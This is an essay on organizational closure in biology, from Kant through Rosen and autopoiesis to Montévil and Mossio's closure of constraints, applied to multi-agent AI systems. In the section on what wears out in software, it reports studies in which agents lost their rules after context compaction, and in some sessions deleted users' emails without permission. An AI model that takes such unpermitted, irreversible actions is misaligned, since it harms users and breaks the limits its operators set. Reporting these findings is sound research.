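# Closure of constraints and autocatalytic sets: testing whether a collective maintains itself

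## Systems that help produce their own conditions

Organizational closure, a concept from theoretical biology, applies to systems whose parts produce and maintain one another. The standard example is a living cell. A cell's proteins soon degrade or lose the shape they need, and the cell breaks them down and builds new ones. After enough turnover, little of the original material remains, but biologists still treat it as the same cell. According to Bich's *Biological Organization* (2024), the relations among the parts persist.

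A computer, by contrast, lasts because its parts are durable, and most of them can sit in a drawer for years. Mossio, Montévil and Longo (2016), in *Theoretical principles for biology*, observe that a computer's components do not disintegrate when someone takes the machine apart. The processor did not make the memory chips and does not need them to remain a processor. When a chip fails, a technician replaces it, but a cell has no outside repairer and cannot stop its processes to wait for repair. As Bich notes, organisms have to keep their processes running to exist, although bacterial spores are a partial exception.

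Philosophers and biologists have tried for more than two centuries to state this difference exactly. Some of their definitions do not mention chemistry, so we can try them on an ant colony, an economy or a group of AI programs.

### Four ideas that are easy to confuse

A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) argues that stability is a poor basis for classifying them, because the norms that govern their persistence have different origins. Much of the confusion comes from treating self-organization, self-maintenance, self-replication and feedback control as the same thing.

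Self-organization is the appearance of an ordered pattern that nobody arranged. In Bénard convection, for example, a thin layer of liquid heated from below breaks up into regular rolling currents. Physicists call such a pattern a dissipative structure because it lasts only while energy or matter flows through it. The currents stop when the heat is turned off, and if it is turned on again, new ones form that don't depend on the old ones. In *Glycemia Regulation*, Bich, Mossio and Soto (2020) contrast such structures with organisms, which have a history and do much to determine their own conditions of existence.

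A self-maintaining system's own activity helps maintain the conditions it needs. A cell's membrane holds the cell's chemistry together, and that chemistry makes new membrane. A flame gives off the heat that keeps its fuel burning, but sources differ on whether such simple systems count as self-maintaining. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) places the step from passive dissipation to active self-maintenance between the flame and the cell, whereas Bich and colleagues call dissipative structures self-maintaining too, and reserve "organized" for living things.

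Self-replication, the making of another thing of the same kind, is distinct from self-maintenance. A mule maintains itself for decades but usually leaves no offspring. A virus replicates without maintaining itself, and *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (2013) points out that producing a new virus depends on a host, whereas the parts of one bacterium produce the next bacterium. John von Neumann designed an abstract automaton that copies itself, but *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) stresses that its transition rules come from outside it. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) instead treats maintenance and replication as fundamentally one physical feat, holding an organization away from thermodynamic equilibrium and reproducing it. That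 may be right about what evolution needs to start, but it is too coarse for classifying individual systems such as the mule. It would be badly misleading for software, because a program can copy itself a million times without repairing anything.

A thermostat works by feedback control. Bich and colleagues list five components that any such loop needs: something that fixes the normal range, a sensor, a detector that compares the reading with the range, a controller, and an effector that acts on the result. In a house these are roughly the dial, the thermometer, the comparison circuit, the switch and the boiler. The loop keeps the room at twenty degrees, a temperature chosen by a person, but it does not maintain the thermostat itself. Bich and colleagues argue that an organism holds its blood sugar steady in order to stay alive, and lets the level change when staying alive requires it. *The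 Triadic Principle of Biology* (2026) illustrates the difference between feedback and closure with two nodes. A and B form a feedback loop if each influences the other, but there is closure only if together they also produce and maintain whatever makes their operation possible.

### From Kant's tree to Kauffman's cycle

In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant used a tree to illustrate how an organism produces and maintains itself. A tree produces other trees, and it grows by turning raw matter into its own substance. Its parts also sustain one another, since the tree produces its leaves and dies if it repeatedly loses them. Kant compared this with a watch, whose wheels move one another but don't make one another, and which doesn't replace missing parts or repair itself when it goes wrong. He granted that each part of a watch is there for the sake of the others, but held that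 the parts of an organism must also produce one another.

Kant did not think this could become an ordinary finding about nature. He wrote that no human reason could hope to understand how mechanical causes alone produce even a blade of grass, though he did not rule out that they do. He treated the idea of an organism as a "natural purpose" as a maxim for guiding research, valid for human judgement but not necessarily for the things themselves, so his account describes the property without providing a way to test for it.

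The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy described organisms as open systems, which keep their form only through constant exchange with their surroundings. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget later took up the problem and thought that openness alone could not fully explain organisms. In a 1967 passage that Rubin and colleagues quote, he wrote that "if the system exists, then something like a closure intervenes". He applied openness to the matter and energy that pass through the organism, and closure to the circular dependence of its parts on one another. Most later accounts combine openness and closure in this way.

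Piaget was vague about what exactly forms the circle, and confusingly, he used the word "closing" for something else. In *Biology and Cognition* (1966), it means an animal's effort to bring enough of its surroundings within reach to be sure of food and safety. An animal that can smell food at a distance can use more of its environment, but it also has a new need to search. Organisms pursue this kind of closing without ever reaching it, whereas they must already have closure among their parts in order to exist.

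In the early 1970s two Chilean biologists, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, gave the idea its best-known name, autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Autopoietic Machine* defines an autopoietic machine as a network of processes that produce components, which in turn regenerate the network through their interactions and mark it off as a concrete unity in space. Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, illustrated this with a computer simulation of a minimal case, but Rubin and colleagues point out that the simulation's essential catalysts came from outside the system.

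Mossio and colleagues object more generally that autopoiesis combines openness to matter with closure of organization without specifying how the two fit together, which constituents belong to the closed part, or at what level of description to look for it. Without those details, they argue, the idea that parts depend on each other for their maintenance also fits the water cycle, in which clouds make rain, rain feeds springs and rivers, rivers fill lakes, and lakes regenerate clouds. A defender could answer that the water cycle does not mark itself off in space, as the second half of the definition requires. But that answer depends on what counts as a boundary, and people have interpreted this broadly. A glossary entry credited to Varela, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Autopoiesis*, gives as examples a cell, an organism "and perhaps a corporation", and the sociologist Niklas Luhmann later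 applied the term "autopoiesis" to societies.

Robert Rosen, an American theoretical biologist, tried to say precisely which part of the system closes. He borrowed two of Aristotle's causes. Suppose that f turns A into B, as an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a reaction) turns one chemical into another. A is the material cause of B, the stuff that goes into it. The enzyme f is the efficient cause, the thing that does the transforming. Enzymes wear out, so something has to make f. Call it Φ. Then something has to make Φ, and the question can go on for ever. As Mossio (2013) sets it out in *Closure, causal*, Rosen stops the regress with three functions that lead back to the start:

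- metabolism, in which f makes B out of A;
- repair, in which Φ makes f out of B;
- replication, in which B makes Φ out of f.

Every efficient cause in the diagram is now produced within it, and only A comes from outside. Rosen called this property closure to efficient causation and defined an organism as any system that has it.

The scheme is formally exact, but it is hard to identify in a cell. B is the raw material in the repair step and the producer in the replication step, and it is not obvious which real molecule plays both roles. Mossio and colleagues call the account a clear step forward but still too abstract to guide experiments, since Rosen gave little help in identifying efficient causes.

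Rosen claimed that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could fully simulate such a system. If he was right, a program might be unable to have closure at all. Mossio and others published a computable model of Rosen's closure in 2009. Rubin and colleagues reply that this model relies on a definition of computation that does not require a program to finish, and that it misrepresents Rosen's original scheme. By their account, Rosen's claim holds only if every computation must halt. But web servers and operating systems run without a planned end, and AI agents can too, so the argument does not settle in advance what a group of running programs can do. Rubin and colleagues call their conclusions on this point provisional.

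Stuart Kauffman, better known for his work on sets of molecules that catalyse one another's formation, explained the physics in 2000. He starts from the idea that work is a constrained release of energy. Gas burning in the open expands in every direction and does little work, but inside a cylinder it can only push the piston. The cylinder is a constraint, which means it changes how a process runs but does not itself change over the time the process takes. Building the cylinder also took work, which for an engine was done in a factory. In a cell, reactions that release energy drive reactions that need it, and these build the enzymes and membranes that channel the next release. Kauffman summarises this as "Work begets constraints beget work", a slogan that Mossio quotes.

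This work-constraint cycle explains how a system can be open and closed at once, because energy flows through the system and some of it goes into rebuilding the channels it flows through. Mossio's condition requires only that the system regenerate at least some of the constraints that make its work possible. A system that rebuilt one constraint in a hundred, and got the rest from elsewhere, would seem to qualify. Mossio and Maël Montévil later addressed this problem by defining closure of constraints in terms of which constraints depend on which. Their work has not ended the argument over definitions. *Autocatalytic Networks at the Basis of Life's Origin and Organization* (Hordijk and Steel, 2018) lists five formal models of life's organization, including autopoiesis, Rosen's systems and Kauffman's sets.

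### What an AI agent system consists of

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its weights, the numbers set during training, determine how it responds. By itself, it does nothing between requests. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, with instructions, memory and tools, so it can act over many steps.

Suppose a company wants an agent to look after a website. The company, as operator, supplies the computers, the permissions and the goal. Ordinary software around the model, called the scaffold, assembles a prompt from the instructions, the task and relevant information from earlier steps. The model returns text. If the text contains a request to use a tool, such as one that edits a file or runs a test, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. Prompts have a limited length and disappear when a run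 ends, so the agent writes notes to a memory file, which the scaffold loads next time. For a large job, the agent may start a subagent, which is a second loop with a prompt written by the first agent. Several agents working this way make up a multi-agent system.

It is not obvious how to count the parts, because ten agents may share one set of weights and differ only in their prompts and files. The parts also change at very different speeds. A prompt grows at every step, a memory file may change over days, and the weights usually stay fixed until a developer retrains the model.

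Circular dependencies are easy to find in agent systems. A note in the memory file shapes the next run, which rewrites the note, and one agent repairs a tool that another uses. Rubin and colleagues, among the few to apply organizational closure to such systems, grant that tool use, persistent memory and feedback introduce a kind of circularity. But they argue that these loops circulate information without regenerating the constraints that make the loops possible, and that the systems depend on objectives, training procedures, infrastructure and energy that others provide.

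Dependence on outside energy does not by itself count against AI systems, because cells depend on it too, as Piaget pointed out. The objection about constraints is more serious. Rubin and colleagues raise it against language models and agent architectures in general, but they do not examine a group whose members write one another's prompts, repair one another's tools and start one another's replacements. Whether any such group produces the conditions for its own continuation, and which conditions those are, has to be determined case by case.

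Whether agents help produce the conditions they depend on bears on whether they form one thing. Ten thousand copies of a customer-service agent, each handling a separate conversation, are an aggregate. If half were deleted, the rest would go on as before. Agents in an assembly line are more connected, since each needs the previous one's output, but like the wheels of Kant's watch, they move each other along without making each other. In a lichen, algae and fungi supply each other with the surroundings they need. Varela's *The Creative Circle* uses lichen as an example of autonomous units forming a new unity, which vanishes when something interrupts the closure between them. *The Interactive Construction of Biological Individuality Through Biotic Entrenchment* (2019) gives the reasoning behind this tradition, which is that without closure, an organism would be only a collection of reactions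 with nothing to tie them together.

If that reasoning carries over to software, mutual production gives a reason to draw a line around a group of agents that does not depend on who owns them or what an observer finds convenient. Lasting or falling apart would also count as success or failure for the group, whatever its operator's goal. The reasoning may not carry over, because proteins decay on their own, while a prompt saved on a disk can stay unchanged for years, and it is not yet clear what maintaining it would mean.

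## Processes and constraints, in cells and in software

A cell keeps little of its material for long. Montévil and Mossio (2015) argue in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* that it maintains constraints instead, which they define by contrast with processes. A process is any change that alters, consumes or produces something. A ramp is a constraint on a ball rolling down it, much as Kauffman's cylinder is on burning gas. The ramp determines where the ball goes, and the rolling neither uses up the ramp nor helps to build it.

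### The two conditions

The formal definition starts with a process in which A becomes B. Something else, C, is a constraint on that process at time scale τ if and only if it meets two conditions:

- At τ, what happens to B is different under the influence of C than without it.
- The aspects of C that make this difference stay unchanged through the process, also at τ.

El-Hani, Coutinho and Leite (2025), in *Closure of Constraints and the Individuation of Causal Systems in Biology*, call the first condition causal power and the second conservation. For causal power, Montévil and Mossio require that C make a difference to B, which can be a difference in probability. C's presence alone is not enough, because adding any object to a situation trivially changes it.

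The time scale τ measures how fast a process runs, and it can be much shorter than the process's total duration. A bacterium may digest lactose for days, but the relevant time scale for lactase, the enzyme that breaks lactose down, is the time the cell needs to digest a given quantity. In many processes, the distance from the end state shrinks as exp(−t/τ), so about 37 per cent of the original distance remains after a time τ. Both conditions must hold at the same τ, because otherwise something could count as a constraint if it stayed unchanged for only a second but affected the process over a year.

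Enzymes meet both conditions. A reaction runs faster with its enzyme than without it, and the enzyme has the same configuration at the end as at the start. The enzyme changes on a shorter time scale, because it binds to the molecule it works on and may gain or lose electrons before it returns to its initial state. On a longer time scale it degrades. It is therefore a constraint only at the time scale of the reaction.

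Blood vessels are a larger example. They carry oxygen close to every cell, whereas without them it would spread through the body by diffusion. According to El-Hani and colleagues, a human body has about 5.6 litres of blood, which circulates three times a minute. The vessels keep their layout during each twenty-second circuit, although the body grows new ones over longer periods.

On this account, a constraint channels a flow of matter or energy that comes from elsewhere and adds none itself. Montévil and Mossio argue that this holds even for the heart, which gives energy to the blood by pumping it, because the word "heart" covers two different things. One is the chemical energy in the muscle cells, which belongs to the process because each heartbeat turns some of it into motion and leaves waste behind. The other is the heart's architecture, which is the constraint because a beat leaves it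 practically unchanged. This architecture includes the heart's shape, the fibres that turn chemical energy into force, and the conduction system that times the contractions.

Whether ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell, is a constraint depends on which process we consider. A reaction that draws its energy from ATP consumes it, so ATP is not a constraint on that reaction. But over the whole transfer of energy from the breakdown of sugar to the reaction that needs it, ATP picks up energy, delivers it and ends as it began, so it is a constraint on the transfer. Montévil and Mossio add that the process itself must restore whatever it took from the constraint before the process ends. If a separate process makes up the loss, what was restored does not qualify as a constraint on the first process.

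A constraint can enable a process without preventing anything. Many reactions that enzymes speed up could happen without them but might take centuries, so the enzymes in effect make these reactions possible within a cell's lifetime.

### Sorting the parts of an agent system

Montévil and Mossio write about organisms and do not classify software. The software classifications in this part come from applying their two conditions to an agent system like the one that looks after a website.

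The system prompt is a fixed block of instructions that the scaffold puts before everything else it sends to the model. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) distinguishes two terms that people often confuse. The context is the text the model receives for one call, and the context window is the maximum length of that text.

A prompt is a constraint rather than the raw material (A) from which the model makes a reply (B), because the model does not use it up. Messenger RNA, the molecule that carries the instructions for building a protein, is a close parallel in cells. Montévil and Mossio count it as a constraint on building the protein because the cell's machinery reads it without consuming it. A prompt also resembles an enzyme. A language model typically gives every possible reply some probability, however small, and the prompt makes some replies likely that would otherwise almost never appear.

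| Part | Process | Does it make a difference? | Does it stay unchanged? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, during a reply | Producing the reply | Yes | Yes | Constraint |
| Weights, during training | Adjusting the model | Yes | No, training alters them | Product of the process |
| System prompt | Replies during a session | Yes | Yes | Constraint |
| Context window (the limit) | Any call to the model | Yes, it caps what the model can read | Yes | Constraint |
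| Context, during one call | Producing the reply | Yes, though some of the text may be idle | Yes | Constraint |
| Context, over a long run | Carrying out the task | Yes | No, it grows and the scaffold shortens it | Only the parts that survive |
| Memory file | A later run | Only if the scaffold loads it | Yes, until an agent edits it | Constraint on runs that load it |
| Tool code | A tool call | Yes | Yes | Constraint |
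| Scheduler | Starting runs at set times | Yes | Yes | Constraint |
| Credentials | Access to an outside service | Yes, while valid | Yes, unless they work only once | Constraint |
| Server | Currents that carry out the computation | Yes | Yes, over seconds or days | Constraint |

A model's weights show most clearly that the same item can be a constraint on one time scale and a product on another. Most agents run on frozen models, according to *Memento-Skills* (2026), because continual retraining is costly and complex. The weights of such an agent constrain every reply while it is in use, but over the weeks of training they are what the process produces. In the simplest form of training, each step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L, where L measures the model's error, ∇L points in the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The step changes θ but not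 η or the code that computes L, so η and that code are constraints on training.

Some newer designs update some of a model's weights during use as well as during training. *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (2026) describes models with an extra set of "fast weights" for this purpose. For each piece of input, the model first updates the fast weights and then applies them to compute its output. The fast weights stay fixed only during the second step, so they are a constraint on that step but not on the reply as a whole. The ordinary weights are a constraint on both because they stay fixed throughout.

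A system prompt can also be both the product of a process and a constraint on what follows. OpenDev, a coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), assembles its system prompt at start-up from a set of sections, leaving out those that do not apply. The assembled prompt then constrains the session.

Memory files more often fail the condition of causal power, because a note on the disk affects nothing until the scaffold puts it into the context. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for investment advice. The scaffold searches the agent's notes for text similar to the question, so it may not load the agent's safety rules. If it doesn't, the file containing them is not a constraint on the reply.

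Text inside the context can also be idle. Mason (2026), in *The Missing Memory Hierarchy*, examined 857 working sessions with AI agents and classed 21.8 per cent of the input as waste, mostly descriptions of tools that the agent never used and old tool results. This waste may still meet the condition. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes that models recall information less accurately as the context gets longer, so useless text can still make the reply worse.

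Nearly everything in the table qualifies as a constraint under some description, because computers usually read data without using it up. The clear exceptions are electricity, prepaid usage credit and single-use passcodes. Credit is still not a constraint if an operator tops it up, for the same reason that a separate process cannot make up the loss in the ATP case. The two conditions exclude much less in software than in a cell, where they separate the machinery from a large flow of food and fuel. It therefore means little that an agent system contains many constraints. It matters more which of them the system itself produces or repairs.

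### Is a prompt a physical thing?

A prompt is text, and it is not obvious how text can act on a physical process. In *How Downwards Causation Occurs in Digital Computers*, Ellis and Drossel (2019) describe how a program does so. Translation programs turn it into machine code, which determines the voltages at the gates of transistors, the tiny switches on a chip. Current flows through a transistor when its gate voltage exceeds a threshold. Loading a different program or different data into the same hardware makes different currents flow. This satisfies the condition of causal power, with the currents as the process.

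*Quantum physics, digital computers, and life from a holistic perspective* (2024) calls these voltages time-dependent constraints. A voltage can change over time and still be a constraint because it only has to stay constant while it switches a transistor, which takes a tiny fraction of a second. The stored prompt has to stay unchanged for the whole reply.

Researchers disagree about whether software itself causes what a computer does or whether only the computer's physical state does. *Recognising Top-Down Causation* (2012) states that all software is non-physical. Ellis and Drossel likewise conclude that algorithms, programs and data are abstract entities with causal powers, and they point out that the same algorithm can run on very different machines. An anonymous referee objected that every abstract variable also has a physical counterpart, such as the state of a memory device, and that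 this counterpart could be the only cause. Ellis and Drossel reply that changing the algorithm changes the currents, so the logic drives the physics. Changing the algorithm does change the currents, but nobody can change the algorithm in a running computer without also changing the physical state that stores it, so the experiment cannot show which of the two is the cause.

For a test of self-maintenance, the constraint has to be the stored prompt, a pattern of charge or magnetisation in some device, rather than the prompt as an abstract sequence of characters. An abstract sequence cannot decay, so no system could maintain it or fail to maintain it. Purely abstract processes, such as an unsorted list becoming a sorted one, also don't fit the theory, although the definition of a constraint, read literally, might allow them. Montévil and Mossio describe processes as changes that take place in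 open thermodynamic conditions, and an abstract list has no thermodynamics.

The wording still matters, because it is the aspect of the stored pattern that has to stay the same. Montévil and Mossio allow for this, since they count a blood vessel as a constraint whether we describe it as a smooth tube or as a collection of cells in the shape of a tube. The parallel with prompts is imperfect because a prompt's wording stays constant while the physical pattern that carries it does not. As an agent works, its scaffold copies the prompt from disk to memory and often sends it to another machine. Montévil and Mossio do not object in principle to constraints that are constant only at some levels of description, but they leave such cases for later work. The definition therefore seems to permit prompts as constraints, but without the detailed support it has for enzymes.

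### What wears out in software

A file that never changes can still be a constraint. The definition requires a constraint to stay unchanged at the timescale τ but does not require it to decay afterwards, so a ramp cut into granite is as much a constraint as an enzyme is. But Montévil and Mossio add that constraints typically degrade over longer times, and then something has to repair or replace them. Nothing has to repair or replace a file that never changes, unlike an enzyme, which the rest of the cell has to replace when it falls apart.

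Ellis and Drossel describe a physical difference between cells and computers that helps explain why software lasts. Signalling molecules in a cell act by changing the shape of other molecules. When a transistor switches, its atoms stay almost exactly where they are and only the electrical conditions change, so running a program barely changes the machine.

Storage does need upkeep, though. Ordinary working memory leaks charge, and its circuits have to rewrite the contents many times a second, so a prompt held there disappears if the power fails. Cosmic rays cause occasional errors, as Ellis and Drossel note, and disks eventually break. Memory circuits and technicians deal with this decay, usually without help from the agents. López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that adding more computation to a passive material is not enough to make a machine lifelike, and that the material itself must help produce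 and repair the constraints that guide the computation.

Instructions in the context can disappear within hours. As Mason points out, the service running the model keeps no state between calls, so an instruction lasts only as long as the scaffold keeps sending it. When the context nears its maximum length, most scaffolds use a process engineers call compaction, in which they ask the model for a summary, discard the full text and continue from the summary.

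Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured what agents lose when their context is compacted. In one test, agents had to recreate a program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read. Three rules banned copying the original, using the internet and submitting unoriginal work. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The goal and the agent's progress survived because the agent could look them up in its files, but the rules existed only in the context.

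This decay is better measured in tokens (words or pieces of words) than in seconds, because its speed depends on the token limit at which the scaffold compacts. The GPT models that Salle and colleagues tested averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run with a limit of 160,000 tokens, and two or fewer with a limit of 380,000.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether such losses change what agents do. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but to delete nothing until told to. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction immediately after compaction reduced the number to 13. This drop shows that the instruction had causal power, in the probabilistic sense that the definition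 allows. Its effect was still weaker than before compaction, perhaps because some summaries had turned the task into deleting spam.

The agent in that experiment ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model well behind the current leaders, so the exact rates may not carry over. The loss was not limited to one model, however. Across the summarising methods that Wang and colleagues tested, only 17 per cent of such instructions survived on average. They also built a separate repair component that collects standing instructions and adds them to each summary, and it kept more than 90 per cent of them.

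Other parts of an agent system stop working without changing. When an access credential expires, the file's contents stay the same, but the service no longer accepts it. A tool written for a website's forms may fail when the site redesigns them, and a note about last year's prices becomes misleading once prices change. By the definition, these items are still conserved but have lost their causal power, at least over the process they were meant for. Proteins, by contrast, usually lose their effect because they have lost their shape.

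*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes a test of whether a system can cope with this kind of change. A system passes if, without human patches, it keeps a set share of its original performance for a set number of days while interfaces and software libraries change. The paper calls this "maintenance closure", but the test measures only performance, so a system could pass even if none of its parts produced any of the others.

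A cell can replace a worn-out enzyme with another of the same kind. But when an interface changes, a tool built for the old one has to be rewritten, because restoring it from a backup brings back the same fault. Maintaining software therefore often means changing it. Agents can rewrite their own tools and notes, and they can put a lost instruction back into the context if a copy survives. They depend on the issuing service for a new credential and on whoever runs the data centre for a new disk.

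## Closure of constraints

When a cell builds a new enzyme, other constraints guide the process, namely messenger RNA and the ribosomes that translate it into protein. In Montévil and Mossio's terms, the enzyme depends on both, and closure is a particular pattern of such dependences.

### When one constraint depends on another

A constraint C1, acting at time scale τ1, depends on C2 if C2, acting at time scale τ2, constrains a process that gives C1 features it needs for its role and would otherwise lack. Painting a spanner red does not help it turn a bolt, so the spanner's role as a constraint does not depend on the paintbrush.

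Repair counts as well as production, and the two can be hard to tell apart. A cell repairs its population of enzymes by replacing individual enzymes.

Dependence between constraints is different from one process supplying another with material. If one enzyme turns X into Y and a second turns Y into Z, the second reaction needs the first, but the first enzyme does not help make the second enzyme.

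Dependence can also be direct or indirect. C1 depends directly on C2 if, for at least one relevant feature of C1, no other process that contributes to that feature at τ2 comes after the one C2 acts on. In cells with a nucleus, a new protein matures in the endoplasmic reticulum, a system of membranes, where other proteins help it reach its final shape. The enzyme's shape therefore depends directly on those helper proteins and only indirectly on the messenger RNA, but the number of copies the cell makes depends directly on the RNA.

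Montévil and Mossio require direct dependence because they think a system as complex as an organism can hold together only if its parts closely control one another. They acknowledge that they give no theoretical justification for this.

### Five constraints, three of them closed

A set of constraints has overall closure if every member meets two conditions:

- It depends directly on at least one other member.
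- At least one other member depends on it, directly or indirectly.

A closed set has strict closure if it cannot be split into two closed sets. Without this condition, two bacteria on opposite sides of the world would together count as one closed system. "Closure" without an adjective means strict closure.

Montévil and Mossio illustrate the definition with a network of five constraints. C1, C2, C3 and C4 each depend on another constraint, while C2, C3, C4 and C5 each help to produce one. Only C2, C3 and C4 do both. They form the closed system, a loop in which C2 depends on C3, C3 on C4, and C4 on C2.

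C1 does nothing to maintain the system, so it is outside it. Similarly, a cow's hoofprint may channel rainwater for weeks but does nothing to maintain the cow. C5 is outside for the opposite reason. It helps maintain the system but does not depend on it, like a rock that steers rainwater towards a plant's roots. The loop would survive the loss of C1 but might not survive the loss of C5, so a constraint can be outside the system and still be important to it.

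A closed system can therefore still rely on any number of external constraints, and the definition sets no minimum share of its constraints that a system must produce. A closed set needs at least two constraints, because each member must depend on another member and help rebuild another. In a system with a hundred constraints, two that rebuild each other can form a closed set even if the other ninety-eight come from elsewhere. So saying that something "has closure" is not very informative unless we also say which constraints are in the closed set and which are external.

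### Why a closed loop needs slow and fast parts

Every constraint in a closed set has two time scales. It acts at τs and is produced or maintained at τd, the time scale of whatever it depends on. In the example, C3 acts at τ3 but depends on C4, so its τd is τ4.

Montévil and Mossio state that in any closed set, τs − τd must be positive for at least one constraint and negative for at least one other. The reason becomes clear if we go round the loop:

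- for C2, the difference is τ2 − τ3;
- for C3, it is τ3 − τ4;
- for C4, it is τ4 − τ2.

The three differences add up to zero, but none of them can be zero, because a constraint has to stay unchanged at the scale on which it acts and changes at the other scale. Some of the differences must therefore be positive and some negative. Larger closed sets also contain at least one loop, since following the dependences from member to member must eventually lead back to a constraint already visited.

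Suppose that C2 acts over a second, C3 over an hour and C4 over a day. If C2 depends on C3, it depends on something slower than itself, which Montévil and Mossio call slow dependence. C3 barely changes within a second, so C2 can treat it as fixed. If C4 depends on C2, the dependence is fast. For C4 to stay the same all day, the one-second process has to run up to 86,400 times, and its effects have to average out. Alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that acts on the hardening of bone, is an example of fast dependence, because cells make the enzyme faster than bone hardens.

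An observer therefore has to watch for long enough to find closure. For an adult mammal, the relevant time scales range from a fraction of a second for nerve signals to a large part of the animal's life for the upkeep of bone.

### The water cycle, and a group of hunters and cooks

The water cycle fails this definition of closure, though it seemed to satisfy looser ones. A cloud becomes rain and rain becomes a river, so each stage turns into the next instead of constraining it. The constraints on the cycle, such as the slope of the ground, come from outside it.

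The philosopher Georg Toepfer has argued that cycles such as the water cycle should count as purposive, as organisms do. In reply, Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, acknowledge that a river digs the bed that guides it. But they argue that the water cycle would exist even if rivers never altered their beds, so its existence does not depend on any constraint that it makes.

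That answer works better for the water cycle as a whole than for a single river, whose course depends on what earlier water carved. A river that shapes its bed still falls short of closure if we count the bed as a single constraint, because closure needs at least two. But we could also treat the upper and lower stretches as separate constraints. The upper stretch affects how much sediment reaches the lower one, and when the lower stretch cuts deeper, erosion can spread upstream. Under this description, which Mossio and Bich do not consider, a river comes uncomfortably close to closure.

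Montévil and Mossio use a group of people to show what requiring direct dependence excludes. Some members hunt and others cook. If hunting and cooking are both constraints on the flow of energy and matter, the hunters and cooks depend on one another. But several processes come between the hunt and the upkeep of anyone's body, so the dependence on hunting is presumably indirect. The group has overall closure because each person's body is already closed. It lacks strict closure because it splits into these separate closed bodies. They want this result because they regard such cooperation as looser than the integration of an organism. They leave a more detailed description of the case to later work.

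Cooking probably fails for the same reason, since digestion comes after it. But splinting someone's broken leg acts on the healing itself. By the definition, a group whose members set one another's bones would have direct dependence, while a group whose members only fed one another would not, even though people need food far more often than splints. Direct dependence therefore measures how closely one part controls the upkeep of another, which can differ greatly from how much the second part needs the first.

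### From closure to purpose

Biologists say that the function of the heart is to pump blood. According to *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009), such statements help explain why hearts exist and also set a standard that a particular heart can fail to meet.

They argue that the main rival theories each do only part of this. Dispositional theories define a part's function as what it contributes to some ability of the whole. In their basic form, these theories don't easily separate functions from irrelevant or harmful effects. For example, a tumour contributes to the body's capacity to waste away, but we wouldn't call that its function. Selected-effects theories define the heart's function as whatever past hearts did that led natural selection to favour them. This explains why hearts exist and what they are supposed to do, but it makes the function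 a fact about ancestors and doesn't explain what the heart contributes now.

Mossio and colleagues start from a proposal by the philosopher Larry Wright. The function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Selected-effects theories spread this loop over many generations. Mossio and colleagues find it in a single living body, where the heart's pumping keeps alive the organs that keep the heart alive. Their argument, with the later additions of Mossio and Bich, has three steps:

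1. The constraints in an organism exist because of one another.
2. The set of constraints therefore contributes to its own existence.
3. What each constraint contributes is therefore its function, and a constraint that fails to make its contribution malfunctions.

*Functions, organization and etiology* (Mossio and Saborido, 2016) gives the resulting definition of function. A part has a function if it exerts a constraint that helps maintain the system's organization, if constraints in that organization maintain the part, and if the system has closure. The heart meets these conditions, but the rock that steers water to a plant does not, because the plant does nothing to maintain the rock.

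Mossio and Bich describe closure of constraints as a kind of purpose that involves no intention. They argue that the goal of an organism's activity is the organism's own existence, whereas a knife's purpose, cutting, is separate from the knife's continued existence. Maturana and Varela had denied that autopoietic systems have goals at all. Mossio and Bich think that denial ignores a real difference between organisms and other systems.

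### Who draws up the list of parts?

Before we can say that a system's constraints exist because of one another, we have to list them, and different observers may list them differently. Dividing one constraint into two can change the result, as in the river example, and a critic could use a finer list to find closure even in a candle flame. Combining constraints can also change the result. Montévil and Mossio allow researchers to treat several constraints that act along a chain of processes as one, especially if the constraints share a time scale. Researchers might do this with the many proteins that help another protein fold. But if we combined hunting and cooking into "providing food", the description would no longer show that hunters and cooks depend on each other.

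Montévil and Mossio have a partial reply. Once we choose a process, its speed determines its time scale, so the time scale isn't up to us. Their example of a blood vessel, which is a tube however finely we describe it, suggests that the level of detail often doesn't matter. But we still have to choose the process, and they note that studying blood flow through one segment of a vein instead of the whole circuit would change the time scale.

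Despite this objection, whether some of the processes and constraints on a given list form a closed set is a matter of fact. But the answer can depend on the list, so anyone judging a disputed case should give the list they used, and we should trust their verdict more if reasonable changes to the list do not alter it. A cell would probably pass on almost any list that a biologist might use, whereas the river passes only if we divide its bed into pieces to make it pass.

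Nobody has a complete list of constraints for any organism, which Montévil and Mossio describe as creating a dilemma. If an incomplete description is enough, the heart and lungs might count as a closed system because each keeps the other going, but if the description must be complete, virtually nothing counts. They propose to ascribe closure only to "maximally closed" systems, which include all the mutually dependent constraints in the best description available. By this criterion, only the whole organism has closure, and the heart and lungs alone do not.

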